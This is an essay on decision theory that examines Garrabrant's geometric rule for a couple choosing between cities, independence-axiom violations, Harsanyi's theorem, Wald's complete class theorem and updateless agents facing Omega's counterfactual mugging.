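Garrabrant gives no utilities for the couple. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice assigns Atlanta a utility of 0.6 and Boston and California 0.3 each, while Bob assigns Atlanta 0.1, Boston 0.5 and California 1.

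| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.295 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

The preference reverses because the effect of a switch on the product depends on the proportional change in each person's expected utility. Without California, switching from Boston to Atlanta doubles Alice's expected utility but cuts Bob's to a fifth. With California likely, the same switch raises hers by 20% and lowers his by only about 9%.

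The rule can also favour leaving the decision to chance. If California is out of the question and the couple goes to Atlanta with probability x and otherwise to Boston, the product is (0.3 + 0.3x)(0.5 − 0.4x), or 0.15 + 0.03x − 0.12x². This is highest at x = 0.125, where it is about 0.152. So the couple would rather take a 12.5% chance of Atlanta than go to Boston for certain, although it likes Boston better than Atlanta. This violates even betweenness, which is weaker than independence and requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank somewhere between them. As California becomes more likely, the best value of x for the cases where the couple doesn't go there rises. It reaches 50% when the chance of California is one in three, and when that chance is above about 54%, the couple should plan on Atlanta for those cases.

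Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten would change none of this, because it would multiply every product by ten. Moving the zero point does matter. If we subtract 0.3 from each of Alice's utilities, Boston's product falls to 0 and Atlanta's to 0.03, so the couple would choose Atlanta even with no prospect of California. Expected utility theory lets us put the zero anywhere, but this rule needs a meaningful one. Garrabrant compares the rule to Nash bargaining, John Nash's method for dividing the gains from an agreement, in which zero is what each side gets if they don't agree. A couple would have to decide whether that means separation, staying where they are, or something else.

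The order of the two averages also matters. Suppose the couple first multiplied their utilities for each city, giving 0.06, 0.15 and 0.30, and then averaged over the chances. They would choose Boston with or without the prospect of California, because they would be maximising the expected value of a single number attached to each outcome. The growth-maximising gambler in *On The Independence Axiom* also averages over the chances last, and Garrabrant agrees that such a gambler satisfies independence.

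### A penny to switch to Boston

The rule assigns every lottery a number, so the couple's ranking is complete and transitive. The ranking also satisfies continuity and depends only on the overall probabilities of the outcomes, as reduction requires. If one plan gives both Alice and Bob a higher expected utility than another, the couple prefers it. The rule violates only one of the four axioms, independence.

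Garrabrant considers the obvious attempt to exploit this. The couple can choose California with either Atlanta or Boston as the fallback, and they choose Atlanta. The job falls through. Someone then offers to let them move to Boston instead for a penny.

A couple that judged its options afresh would compare 0.15 with 0.06 and pay. It would end up in Boston a penny poorer, when it could have chosen Boston as the fallback for free. But a couple that follows Garrabrant's rule still compares whole plans. It declines because paying would change its plan from one worth 0.295 to one worth slightly less than 0.270. In Garrabrant's words, Bob "can take a hit in this world" because he does so well in the others.

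One reader asked in what sense the couple prefers Boston if it refuses every offer to go there. As in the reply about Allais's gambles, the couple's preferences are about whole plans. It prefers Boston when it is choosing only between the two cities, but it prefers Atlanta as the fallback when it is likely to move to California.

Garrabrant also imagines that the couple never discussed a fallback. Bob got the offer and they decided to go, but the job lost its funding overnight. Now they have to choose between Atlanta and Boston for the first time. Garrabrant thinks they might ask what they would have planned if they had considered this earlier, and then go to Atlanta.

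This goes further than paying Omega, because the couple's life in California does not depend on where they would otherwise have gone. Bob's good prospects in that other place count in Alice's favour only if each of them having had a fair share of the chances matters in itself.

Many people would draw the opposite conclusion about fairness. Bob has just lost the job he most wanted, and the couple's plan now sends him to the city he likes least. One commenter suggested that the couple should look at what actually happened and do more for whichever of them had worse luck, which would favour Boston. Another commenter was persuaded by the example and called it the only compelling argument they had seen for rejecting one of the axioms. The two disagree about whether fairness concerns the chances people had or what they end up with, and the couple assume an answer to that question in their arithmetic.

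### One treat and two children

How chances are divided matters most obviously when two people want something they can't share. In Machina's example, a parent has one treat and loves both of their two children equally. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the treat but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. An expected-utility maximiser can't have this preference, because an even mixture of two equally good options is as good as each.

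Under the geometric rule, tossing a coin for the treat is better than giving it to either child outright. If the treat is worth 1 to the child who gets it and 0 to the other, giving it outright makes the product of their expected utilities 1 × 0 = 0. Tossing a coin gives each child an expected utility of 1/2, so the product is 1/4.

Now suppose the coin lands heads, so the treat should go to the first child. The second child objects that the parent prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat away outright, and so should toss again. If the parent had to judge the situation afresh, the child would be right, and the same objection would hold after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat. Machina's parent gives the first child the treat because the second has already had a fair chance.

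Bradley and Stefánsson give a reason not to toss again. A policy of tossing once more after heads would give the second child a 3/4 chance of the treat overall and the first child only 1/4. By the geometric rule, that policy scores 3/16, compared with 4/16 for one toss. The parent who counts the chances each child had at the start therefore does not want to toss again.

They also notice that such a parent has a reason to avoid information. If the parent learns how the coin landed before deciding which child goes with heads, the coin can no longer give the children equal chances. The parent's use of the coin only works while nobody knows the result, although avoiding information looks like a fault if one thinks that free information can never hurt.

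Bradley and Stefánsson argue differently about fairness than about Allais's choosers, who they think should give up reduction. In the case of the treat, they give up separability, because they think the chance itself benefits a child and going back on the toss would take that benefit away. They test this with a case where you can give a good to one person or toss a coin between two others, with the winner getting slightly less than the first person would. Before the toss, spreading the chances may seem worth the small loss. After the toss, giving the good to the first person would be more efficient, but they think you should keep to the result.

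The geometric rule can't explain that judgement. Whichever option you choose, at least one of the three has no chance of getting anything, so the product is zero for both options. In general, once somebody's expected utility is zero, nothing else about the plan can change its score. The case for caring about the distribution of chances is therefore stronger than the case for this formula.

The economist Peter Diamond had raised the problem for expected utility much earlier. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), he objected that a society should be allowed to prefer a fair lottery to giving a good to one person outright. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* gives the example of a kidney that two patients need. If it makes no difference which patient receives it, expected utility theory implies that a lottery between them is no better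 than giving it to either one outright.

People care about such chances, but they don't reliably stick to choices based on them. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) asked laboratory subjects to choose both before and after some uncertainty was resolved. The most common pattern was to choose equal chances beforehand, then switch to the fairer result afterwards. The subjects may have been inconsistent over time, or they may not have judged their options only by what could still happen. Either way, the experiment doesn't support treating the couple's plan as what most people would do. Many couples who had planned on Atlanta might go to Boston once they knew that Bob had lost the job.

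### Adding the missing offer to the outcome

A commenter argued that the couple doesn't violate independence. Moving to Atlanta after Bob fails to get the offer is a different outcome from moving there when there was never any prospect of a job. If we include "no offer" in the description of the outcome, the couple can have one utility function that ranks Atlanta above Boston in exactly those cases.

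This doesn't work with the utilities above. Let p be the chance of California. The plan with Atlanta as the fallback scores (0.6 − 0.3p)(0.1 + 0.9p), and the plan with Boston scores 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5p). Atlanta is the better fallback only when p is between 1/3 and 1, which includes the 80% case we saw earlier. At 20%, Boston is better, with a score of 0.180 against 0.151 for Atlanta. In both cases the couple chooses between "Atlanta, no offer" and "Boston, no offer", and no single ranking of those two outcomes explains both choices.

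The description of the outcome would have to include how likely the offer had been. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes can be described this way, and that a preference for fair chances then satisfies the separability conditions, at least formally. But if outcomes were described this finely, the axiom would rule out almost no preferences, as also happens when the regret of Allais's choosers is included in the outcome.

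Another commenter thought the couple's agreement explained the difference. Once Alice has been promised Atlanta, Bob is choosing between Atlanta and Boston with an upset Alice. He still prefers Boston in itself, but the promise has made it worse. An expected-utility maximiser could go to Atlanta for that ordinary reason. This explanation doesn't cover the version in which the job disappears overnight, because nobody has made Alice a promise. If the couple should still go to Atlanta then, the reason must be the chance itself.

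### Harsanyi's theorem and the couple

The commenters' most serious objection comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the premises of his main theorem simply:

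- Each member's evaluation of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- So does the group's.
- If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. This is the Pareto principle applied to lotteries.

It follows that the group should always choose the option with the highest weighted sum of its members' utilities, with a fixed weight for each member.

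Their proof is easy to follow for two people. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each get either their worst outcome or some particular improvement on it, and set the couple's utility at 0 when both get their worst. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the improvement or neither does. In another, it decides which one of them gets it. Each person has a 1/2 chance of the improvement in both lotteries, so by the Pareto principle the couple must be indifferent between them. If W is the couple's utility, then

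½W(both) + ½ × 0 = ½W(only Alice) + ½W(only Bob),

and so W(both) = W(only Alice) + W(only Bob). When Bob's outcome is fixed, the Pareto principle makes the couple follow Alice's preferences, which means that W(only Alice) is her own utility multiplied by some constant. The same holds for Bob. The couple's utility is therefore a weighted sum.

No fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities fits the couple's two choices. Moving from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's utility by 0.3 and lowers Bob's by 0.4. If Alice's weight is a and Bob's is b, the couple should prefer Atlanta exactly when 0.3a > 0.4b. Adding an 80% chance of California divides both sides by five, so their preference should stay the same. Each plan can still be optimal under some weights, but the couple would need different weights for different problems.

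Under the geometric rule, as in Harsanyi's proof, the two coin tosses are equally good because each person's expected utility is the same in both. But Harsanyi then scores each toss by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes, which the geometric rule does not do. That step uses the group's independence axiom, so the theorem assumes that the couple satisfies independence and can't show that they ought to. It does show what they would give up by satisfying it. If a couple satisfies all four axioms and the Pareto principle, and is indifferent about which of them gets an indivisible good, they must treat a fair coin toss for it as no better than giving it to one of them outright.

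Mongin writes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994) that Amartya Sen developed Diamond's criticism in 1970 and that Harsanyi responded in 1975. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think highly of the theorem but still list the rejection of independence among the objections to its premises.

As Thoma argued in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, it is hard to show that agents whose attitudes to lotteries are among their ends do badly by their own standards when they violate the axioms. A couple that wants to share its chances fairly is such an agent, so it is hard to defend holding the couple to the axioms on that ground. Machina likewise complained that arguments about dynamic inconsistency assume a version of the separability that agents who don't maximise expected utility reject. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) calls this complaint "quite compelling".

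Another commenter replied that a couple doesn't have preferences in the relevant sense. It has a procedure for making joint decisions, which may be inefficient for good practical reasons, such as preventing people from lying about what they want. On this view, calling the geometric rule a kind of rationality confuses a compromise between two agents with the preferences of one. Garrabrant asked why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple does not. He thinks it makes sense for a person to treat their own different kinds of preferences the way the couple treats those of its two members.

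His argument is weakest here. Alice can complain if she does badly so that Bob can do well, but it's less clear that anything unfair has happened when a person sacrifices their wish for a quiet life to their ambition. Someone could accept everything he says about the couple and still think that one person, or an artificial agent with one goal, ought to satisfy independence.

Wei Dai gave an example in which even agents with one goal each would have trouble forming a group that satisfies independence. One AI wants to turn at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn at least 60% into staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail if they fight. They might instead build a joint successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If the weights were equal, and staples had a 51% chance of success and paperclips 49%, the successor would pursue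 only staples. The paperclip AI would refuse to merge if it knew this. It might accept a successor that gave each goal close to an even chance, but no weighted sum ranks such a mixture strictly above both pursuing only staples and pursuing only paperclips.

A commenter proposed that the AIs toss a coin they both trust and then build a successor with the winner's goal. This solves the problem without creating an agent that violates independence, because the successor has one utility function and no wish to toss again. The couple could likewise satisfy the axiom from now on by drawing lots once and adopting the winner's preferences. Another commenter pointed out that even odds would make sense only if the two AIs were about equally likely to win a fight, so the coin might have to be weighted.

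### Side payments

The couple might not need a lottery if Bob could compensate Alice. Suppose they can transfer utility one to one. If the job falls through, they could go to Boston and Bob could give Alice 0.35 of his 0.5. Alice would then have 0.65 and Bob 0.15, compared with 0.6 and 0.1 in Atlanta, so both would be better off than if they had carried out their plan. A commenter made this objection without numbers, comparing the payment to an insurance policy.

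Garrabrant agrees that if compensation is this easy, the couple should maximise the sum of their utilities and settle the difference with a payment. Boston then beats Atlanta by 0.8 to 0.7 whether or not there was a chance of California, so the couple no longer violates independence. But he assumes that nothing Bob could do would compensate Alice efficiently, which is why Garrabrant's example is a decision as large as where to spend the rest of their lives.

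That assumption seems too strong for most couples, who can make up for a move in many ways, such as by putting one partner's career first or visiting family more often. If Bob can make up for even part of the difference, Boston may be the better fallback. Examples like Diamond's are harder to avoid, because the winner can't offer anything that would compensate a patient who dies without a kidney.

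### Sequences that make both worse off

The couple's rule is equivalent to a form of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The ex-ante version of this view takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function that gives extra weight to low values, and adds up the results. If that function is the logarithm, the sum ranks plans exactly as the product of the expectations does. Gustafsson (2021) shows in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that every rule of this kind, including the couple's, can recommend a series of choices that lowers everyone's expectations if it is applied afresh at each choice.

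The following numbers fit his example. After a fair coin toss, Alice and Bob can always choose 4 units of well-being each. If the coin lands heads, they can instead choose 7 for Alice and 2 for Bob. If it lands tails, they can instead choose 2 for Alice and 7 for Bob.

| Policy | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares after either result | 4 | 4 | 16 |
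| Unequal shares after either result | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 |

Once the coin has landed, equal shares score 4 × 4 = 16 and unequal shares score 7 × 2 = 14, so a couple that updates chooses equal shares however the coin lands. Both members therefore have a lower expectation than they could have had. Taking the product in each final outcome and then averaging would satisfy independence, but the couple would then prefer equal shares even before the toss, by 16 to 14, and so would still choose a plan that was worse in expectation for both.

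A couple that scores whole policies takes the unequal shares and avoids the problem. Gustafsson also considers this version and raises two objections to it.

The first is that the couple has to judge its plans from some starting point, and he thinks any choice of one is arbitrary. Alice and Bob judged theirs from the week before the offer, when California had an 80% chance. Suppose they had started from their wedding day, when they would have given it only a 10% chance, and had to name one city for every case in which it didn't happen. They should then have named Boston. Starting from each person's first decision doesn't help, because two people who take turns choosing would start from different points and could together bring about the bad sequence. The beginning of time gives everyone the same starting point, but there was then some chance that Alice or Bob would never exist, and it isn't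 clear what their expected well-being was.

An updateless agent is supposed to start from its prior. This settles the matter for one agent, though Meacham's doubts about which prior to use apply here too, but it doesn't help a couple who began with different beliefs and met later.

Gustafsson's other complaint is that the policy no longer favours the worse off by the time we act. After heads, everyone knows that the options are either 4 each or 7 for Alice and 2 for Bob, and the policy requires the unequal shares. He finds it strange to care about what people could have expected before the toss when we now know the result. He denies that this undermines his first argument, because expectations before the toss matter to someone choosing a policy at that point, even if they stop mattering later.

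A defender of the policy can answer that Bob had as good a chance of the 7 as Alice did, and would have chosen the gamble himself. This is convincing if Bob did choose it, or if the couple regularly faces such tosses and each sometimes wins, but less convincing if nobody asked him. In the version where the job disappears overnight, Bob is told to accept Atlanta because of an agreement he would have made, in return for a life in California he didn't get.

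## Expected-utility weights recovered from an undominated policy

At least one argument for expected utility doesn't involve the updating that Garrabrant objects to. It compares whole policies from the start, as an updateless agent does, and requires only that the agent not choose a dominated one. The argument is based on the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). Wald was studying rules for turning data into decisions, and such a rule is a policy.

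Suppose there are finitely many worlds the agent might be in, each policy's result in each world is a number, and the agent can randomise among policies. Then every undominated policy maximises a weighted sum of its results across the worlds, for some non-negative weights. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, they look like probabilities, and the weighted sum looks like an expected utility.

### A line touching the edge of a set

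With two worlds, we can draw the proof, as Rougier (2017) does in the lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory*. We plot each policy as a point, with its result in the first world as the horizontal coordinate and its result in the second as the vertical coordinate. The agent can reach any point on the straight line between two policies by randomising between them, so the available points form a convex set, a shape with no dents or holes.

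If a policy is undominated, the region above and to the right of its point, edges included, contains no other available point. Neither this region nor the set of available policies has dents, so a straight line through the policy's point separates them. The line slopes downwards or, in extreme cases, is level or vertical. For some weights w₁ and w₂, the sum w₁x + w₂y is constant along the line. Every available policy lies on or below the line, so none has a higher weighted sum. With three worlds, a plane replaces the line, and the argument extends to any finite number of worlds.

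The converse is easier to prove. If a policy maximises a weighted sum and every weight is positive, no other policy dominates it, because a dominating policy would have a higher sum.

*Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) uses an example to show why the agent must be able to randomise. Three policies are worth (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1) in two worlds. Neither of the other policies dominates (2, 2), since each does worse in one world, but no weights make (2, 2) the best policy. If the first world has weight w, the other two policies score 10 − 9w and 1 + 9w. At least one of these is always 5.5 or more, while (2, 2) always scores 2. If the agent can choose between the other two by tossing a fair coin, it averages 5.5 in both worlds, which dominates (2, 2).

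Some of the weights may have to be zero. Suppose you forecast the probability p that a coin will land heads, and lose (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it doesn't. Forecasting 0 is undominated, because any other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. But raising the forecast to 0.01 would increase the loss on tails by 0.0001 and reduce the loss on heads by about 0.02. If heads has any positive weight, some small increase in the forecast lowers the expected loss, so forecasting 0 is optimal only if heads has zero weight. A commenter raised a case of this kind against the original version of Demski's post, in which he had said the weights would be positive, and he corrected it. Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, states the version that holds: with finitely many worlds, every undominated policy is optimal for some set of weights, whatever the shape of the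 set of results.

Demski prefers this argument to money pumps because it concerns the decision the agent actually faces. He sees no reason for hypothetical trades to constrain real choices if only consequences matter. With this argument, one can show the agent a better policy among those it already has. He notes that the economist Charles Manski holds a similar view about real choices but also dismisses the complete class theorem. Demski thinks the theorem answers Manski's concerns almost exactly.

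The better policy can be hard to find in practice. Rougier points out that you can know your rule is dominated without knowing which rule dominates it, and that an undominated rule you know of may not dominate yours. Statisticians still widely use maximum likelihood, which estimates a quantity by the value that makes the data most probable, although Charles Stein showed that another method dominates it in some standard problems.

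### What the theorem implies about paying Omega

In the counterfactual mugging, we can treat the two sides of the coin as the two worlds. Listing the world where Omega asks for money first, paying gives (−100, 10,000) and refusing gives (0, 0). Neither dominates the other. If w is the weight on the world where Omega asks, paying scores

−100w + 10,000(1 − w) = 10,000 − 10,100w,

and refusing scores 0. Paying is therefore best when w is below 100/101, or about 0.990, and refusing is best when w is above it. At exactly 100/101 the two tie. An agent that pays half the time, and whom Omega rewards half the time, is also undominated, but its policy fits only that one weight.

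Avoiding domination doesn't settle whether to pay. An agent that weights each outcome of the fair coin by its probability will pay, but the theorem doesn't require the weights to equal the probabilities. An agent that updates after seeing tails puts all its weight on the world where Omega asks for payment, so it refuses, and its policy is also undominated.

A second choice narrows the range. If Omega asked for $5,000 instead of $100 for the same reward, paying would be best only for weights below 2/3. An agent that pays $100 but refuses to pay $5,000 fits any weight between 2/3 and 0.990. An agent that refused to pay $100 but agreed to pay $5,000 would fit no weight, although neither of its choices is dominated by the alternative on offer.

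In the statistical problems Wald studied, updating follows from the weights, so we don't have to assume it. Rougier proves that we can find the best policy for given weights by taking each possible observation separately, updating the weights on it, and choosing the best act. This greatly simplifies the search. But the proof assumes that an act's result depends only on the act and the world, so it doesn't cover the mugging.

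### Alice and Bob in place of worlds

The geometry also works with coordinates other than worlds. Demski uses people, so each policy has a result for each person, and a policy is dominated if the group could change it to help someone without making anyone else worse off. The theorem then gives each person a weight, and an undominated policy maximises the weighted sum of their utilities.

With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the couple who rank plans by the product of their expected utilities choose Atlanta as the fallback when they have an 80% chance of going to California. This plan gives Alice an expected utility of 0.36 and Bob 0.82. We can recover suitable weights by setting each person's weight equal to the other's expected utility, so Alice's weight is 0.82 and Bob's is 0.36, a ratio of about 2.28 to 1. These weights work because the line they define just touches the curve of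 equal products at the chosen point, and every available plan lies on or below that line.

If California isn't possible, the product rule selects a 12.5% chance of Atlanta and an 87.5% chance of Boston. That gives Alice 0.3375 and Bob 0.45. The same method then yields weights of about 1.33 to 1.

| Problem | Chosen plan | Alice, Bob | Weights from the method above | All the weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
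| 80% chance of California | Atlanta as the fallback | 0.36, 0.82 | 2.28 to 1 | 1.33 to 1 or higher |
| No chance of California | 12.5% chance of Atlanta, otherwise Boston | 0.3375, 0.45 | 1.33 to 1 | exactly 1.33 to 1 |

With the first weights, Atlanta scores 2.28 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.47 in the second problem, and Boston scores 2.28 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.18. A couple who kept those weights would go to Atlanta for certain, whether or not California had ever been a possibility.

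Each choice looks like expected-utility maximisation, but no single set of weights explains the couple's preferences in both problems. A ratio of exactly 4 to 3 appears in both rows of the last column, but with those weights the couple would be indifferent between Atlanta and Boston in both problems. They actually prefer Atlanta as the fallback to California and would give something up to keep it. If choosing Atlanta lowered each partner's expected utility by 0.005, the product of their expected utilities would still be 0.289, compared with 0.270 for Boston, so they would still choose Atlanta. Only weights of about 1.55 to 1 or higher would fit that choice, and with those weights they would choose Atlanta in the second problem as well.

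Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, the complete class argument doesn't require the group's preferences to satisfy independence, but it gives weights for only one choice at a time. The couple's choices are undominated even though the weights on the two members change from one decision to the next. So if a utilitarian group must keep the same weights across decisions, Demski goes too far in calling the group version a strong argument that rational groups should be utilitarian.

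Not every change in the weights is a problem. Demski also describes work by the AI researcher Andrew Critch on groups whose members disagree about the facts. The best policies for such a group multiply each member's weight by the probability that member gave to what the group later observes. Suppose Alice thought a job offer was 80% likely, Bob thought it was 40% likely, and they started with equal weights. If the offer arrived, Alice would have twice Bob's weight. If it didn't, she would have a third of his, because she gave that result a 20% chance and he gave it 60%. Unlike the couple's weights under the product rule, both of these sets of weights come from one policy with one set of starting weights.

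### Representing one choice and guiding many

A commenter on Demski's post objected that we can use the theorem to describe a choice after someone has made it, but not to explain how they made it. Nash bargaining, for example, always leads to an undominated agreement. We can find weights for that agreement afterwards, but the bargainers didn't use them, and no single set of weights would pick the Nash agreement in every bargaining problem. The commenter thought this also counted against the usual argument for weighting worlds by probabilities. Demski largely agreed and said he would like to know what alternative theory the objection suggested.

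The objection matters because some decision rules that violate independence nearly always produce choices that look like expected-utility maximisation. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that an agent who judges a policy by its worst result across the worlds chooses as if maximising expected utility, provided it chooses in Wald's way. In Demski's example, this agent would toss a coin between (1, 10) and (10, 1), because that gives an expected 5.5 in each world, the best worst-case result available. If the two worlds have equal weights, that policy is also among those that maximise expected utility, so we can't tell from this choice that the agent never averages across worlds.

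A trader in a financial market can look like an expected-utility maximiser when choosing one plan, but not when choosing several acts separately. Suppose an asset will pay either $1 or nothing. The trader thinks the chance that it pays is somewhere between 30% and 70%, and judges each trade by the least favourable chance in that range. At a price of 40 cents, buying loses 10 cents on average if the chance is 30%, and selling loses 30 cents on average if it is 70%, so the trader does neither. The trader also does neither at 60 cents. Someone with a single probability would be content to stay out at 40 cents only if the chance was exactly 40%, and at 60 cents only if it was exactly 60%, so no single probability fits both decisions.

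Now suppose the trader has to give instructions before learning the price, which is equally likely to be 40 or 60 cents whether or not the asset pays. An instruction to buy if the price is 40 and sell if it is 60 gains 10 cents on average, whether or not the asset pays. This dominates staying out and is the trader's best plan. An expected-utility maximiser who thought the asset had a 50% chance of paying would do the same. Traders call such instructions limit orders. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020) prove in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* that when markets work this way, all the investment behaviour of traders who are averse to unknown odds looks like expected-utility maximisation. James Dow and Sérgio da Costa Werlang had found earlier that such traders may refuse to trade over a wide range of prices when they know the price first.

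An updateless agent is like the trader who gives instructions in advance. Its one policy will usually fit some set of weights, but it then maximises expected utility only in a very weak sense. Requiring the same weights for every menu constrains behaviour much more, because it rules out the couple's preferences and the trader's refusals. Nesov thought an updateless theory lacked this kind of coherence, which a single decision cannot provide.

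The weights that fit the couple's choices in the two problems depend on what we count as one decision. Suppose a fair coin decides which problem they will face, and they make one plan in advance for both. By the product rule, they should arrange a total chance of 37.5% of ending up in Atlanta. It doesn't matter which problem that chance comes from, and weights of 4 to 3 fit the whole plan. The conflict appears only when they treat the problems as separate. Changing the odds of facing each problem, or adding a third problem, might lead to different weights again.

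### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that each policy has a numerical result in each world, which requires complete and transitive preferences within a world, as Thornley pointed out. The theorem also requires that a coin toss between two results be worth their average, since otherwise randomising wouldn't fill in the straight lines in the diagram. The proof therefore uses expected utility for coin tosses within each world to derive it across worlds.

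Demski tries to do without this by treating each way the coins might land as a separate world. He says that any violation of independence then becomes a dominated choice. We can test this on the couple by separating the world where Bob gets the offer from the world where he doesn't. If Boston is better than Atlanta for the couple in the world without the offer, then planning on Boston dominates planning on Atlanta, because the plans differ only there. But this assumes that the couple can rank the cities in that world without considering California, which is what they deny. So Demski's suggestion still assumes a form of separability, but between worlds instead of between stages of a plan.

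Wei Dai's most general version of updateless decision theory drops the assumption, because it assigns utility to the complete list of what happens across all worlds. Individual worlds may then have no utilities of their own to which the theorem's weights could apply.

Randomisation can also fail in the cases that interest updateless theorists. A predictor might give the agent nothing in either world if it detects that the agent intends to toss a coin. In Demski's example, the mixture worth 5.5 in both worlds would then be unavailable, so the policy worth (2, 2) would be undominated even though no weights make it best.

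Finally, the list of worlds has to be finite and the same for every policy. This is reasonable in the mugging, because the coin lands the same way whatever the agent would do. There are versions for infinitely many worlds, but Rougier describes them as highly technical, and Demski thinks the case for weighting by probabilities is weaker there.

### Whether a fixed prior would keep the weights constant

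A defender of expected utility can reply that an updateless agent's fixed prior is already a natural source of constant weights. The coin is fair whether Omega asks for $100 or $5,000, so the weights on heads and tails should stay at 1/2 in both problems.

This is a good reason to keep the probabilities constant, but the weights in the theorem combine how likely a world is with how much its results count. If we measure the results after heads in cents instead of dollars, we must divide the weight on heads by 100 to leave every comparison unchanged. An agent that refuses to pay Omega might think tails is at least 99% likely, or it might think the coin is fair and care at least 100 times as much about a dollar in the world where Omega asks. A fixed prior rules out only the first explanation. In the couple's case there is no probability to hold constant, because Alice's and Bob's weights represent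 how much each of them counts. Another commenter on Demski's post, who had worked on the same question for groups, said the theory "sheds no light" on how to choose such weights.

The reply also assumes that the agent uses its prior to average. The agent that ranks policies by their worst result refuses to pay Omega even if it is certain the coin is fair, and its refusal fits only weights of about 0.990 or more on tails. In a mirror-image game, where Omega asks for $100 after heads and rewards the agent after tails, the agent also refuses, but this refusal fits only weights of about 0.990 or more on heads. Its prior is 1/2 in both games, and no single set of weights fits both refusals. We can conclude that the agent should have used 1/2 as the weight both times only if we assume that it should maximise expected utility under its prior.

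If both games used the same toss, they would make up the symmetric mugging, in which always paying dominates always refusing. If the agent chose one policy for the pair, the rule that led it to refuse each game separately would lead it to pay in both, and its choice would fit the fair coin. Facing many decisions might therefore give an agent a reason to keep the weights constant, provided it also has a reason to treat those decisions as one.

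## The endlessly repeated mugging: the case for coherence across decisions

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an essay on how an updateless agent could learn, begins with a repeated version of the counterfactual mugging. The coin lands tails and you pay Omega $100. A week later Omega returns, says it is still using the same toss, and asks for another $100. It will ask every week, forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 each week, provided it predicted that you would have paid that week after tails.

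The agent now faces the mugging endlessly many times instead of once, though a single policy still covers every occasion. Some people who would gladly pay the first time begin to feel foolish long before the hundredth.

### One coin, every week

Judged from the prior, paying in any given week is worth $4,950, as in the single mugging, whatever you do in the other weeks. The best policy is therefore to pay every time. Over the first 100 weeks, this brings in $1 million after heads and costs $10,000 after tails, for an expected gain of $495,000. The essay assumes that money counts for slightly less the later it comes, so that an endless series has a finite value. This shrinks each week's gain and loss in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice.

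Nothing you learn can change this. You could inspect the coin, watch a recording of the toss, or go twenty years without receiving any money. All of that would be evidence that the coin landed tails, and the policy already specifies what to do after tails.

Suppose instead that Omega tossed a new coin every week. The expected gain over 100 weeks would still be $495,000, but a single head would more than cover the cost of 99 tails, so you would lose money only if all 100 coins landed tails. People who always pay would almost certainly get rich. Some of the appeal of paying Omega once may come from imagining a long run like this, in which the gains eventually arrive, even though they never arrive when there is only one coin and it has landed tails.

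Some readers of the essay weren't troubled by the example. One said it was no different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another was content to pay every week. The author conceded that the example would probably persuade only people who already shared the worry. The readers are right about the arithmetic, since Omega could raise the same doubt in one visit by asking for more money. But the repeated version also gives the agent unlimited time to reconsider, and shows that an agent with a fixed prior has no use for that time.

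### A digit of pi

Omega can also replace the coin with a binary digit of pi that you haven't calculated, so you give 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. If the digit is 1, Omega asks for $100 every week. If it is 0, Omega rewards you if you would have paid. An agent that is updateless about mathematics as well as coins will keep paying even after it has calculated that the digit is 1.

This is harder to accept because the agent would receive the $10,000 only in an impossible case. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but a digit that is 1 could not have been 0, and supposing otherwise contradicts arithmetic. It isn't clear what Omega would be predicting in that case, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The reader who was happy to pay every week on the coin leaned towards never paying on the digit.

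A defender of paying can answer that the two cases look the same to the agent beforehand. The agent would accept the same bets on the digit as on the coin and have the same reason to bind itself to pay. If that reason justifies paying after tails, it also justifies paying when the digit is 1. Anyone who would pay only in the coin case therefore needs a different reason, such as the belief that other possible worlds matter.

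Using a digit of pi also makes it harder to say which prior the agent should use. Paying seems more reasonable for a digit trillions of places along than for one near the beginning, and hardly anyone would pay on the grounds that pi might have started with a 4. Yet each of us once didn't know that it starts with a 3. An agent that judges everything by what it believed before it knew any arithmetic could follow a bad strategy forever because it once couldn't do a calculation.

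Another reader suggested that perhaps you should stop paying on the day by which you would have calculated the digit yourself. Suppose the calculation would have taken you 1,000 days. If Omega had first appeared on day 1,001, you would have known the answer and refused. But this is an argument for updating on the calculation, which the agent with a fixed prior doesn't do.

### Why a broad prior can prevent learning

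Updateless agents can learn from evidence, as the one in Dai's urn example did. Yudkowsky has stressed that such an agent learns by responding to information as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to avoid finding things out. The difficulty arises when what the agent gets in one possible world depends on what it would do in another.

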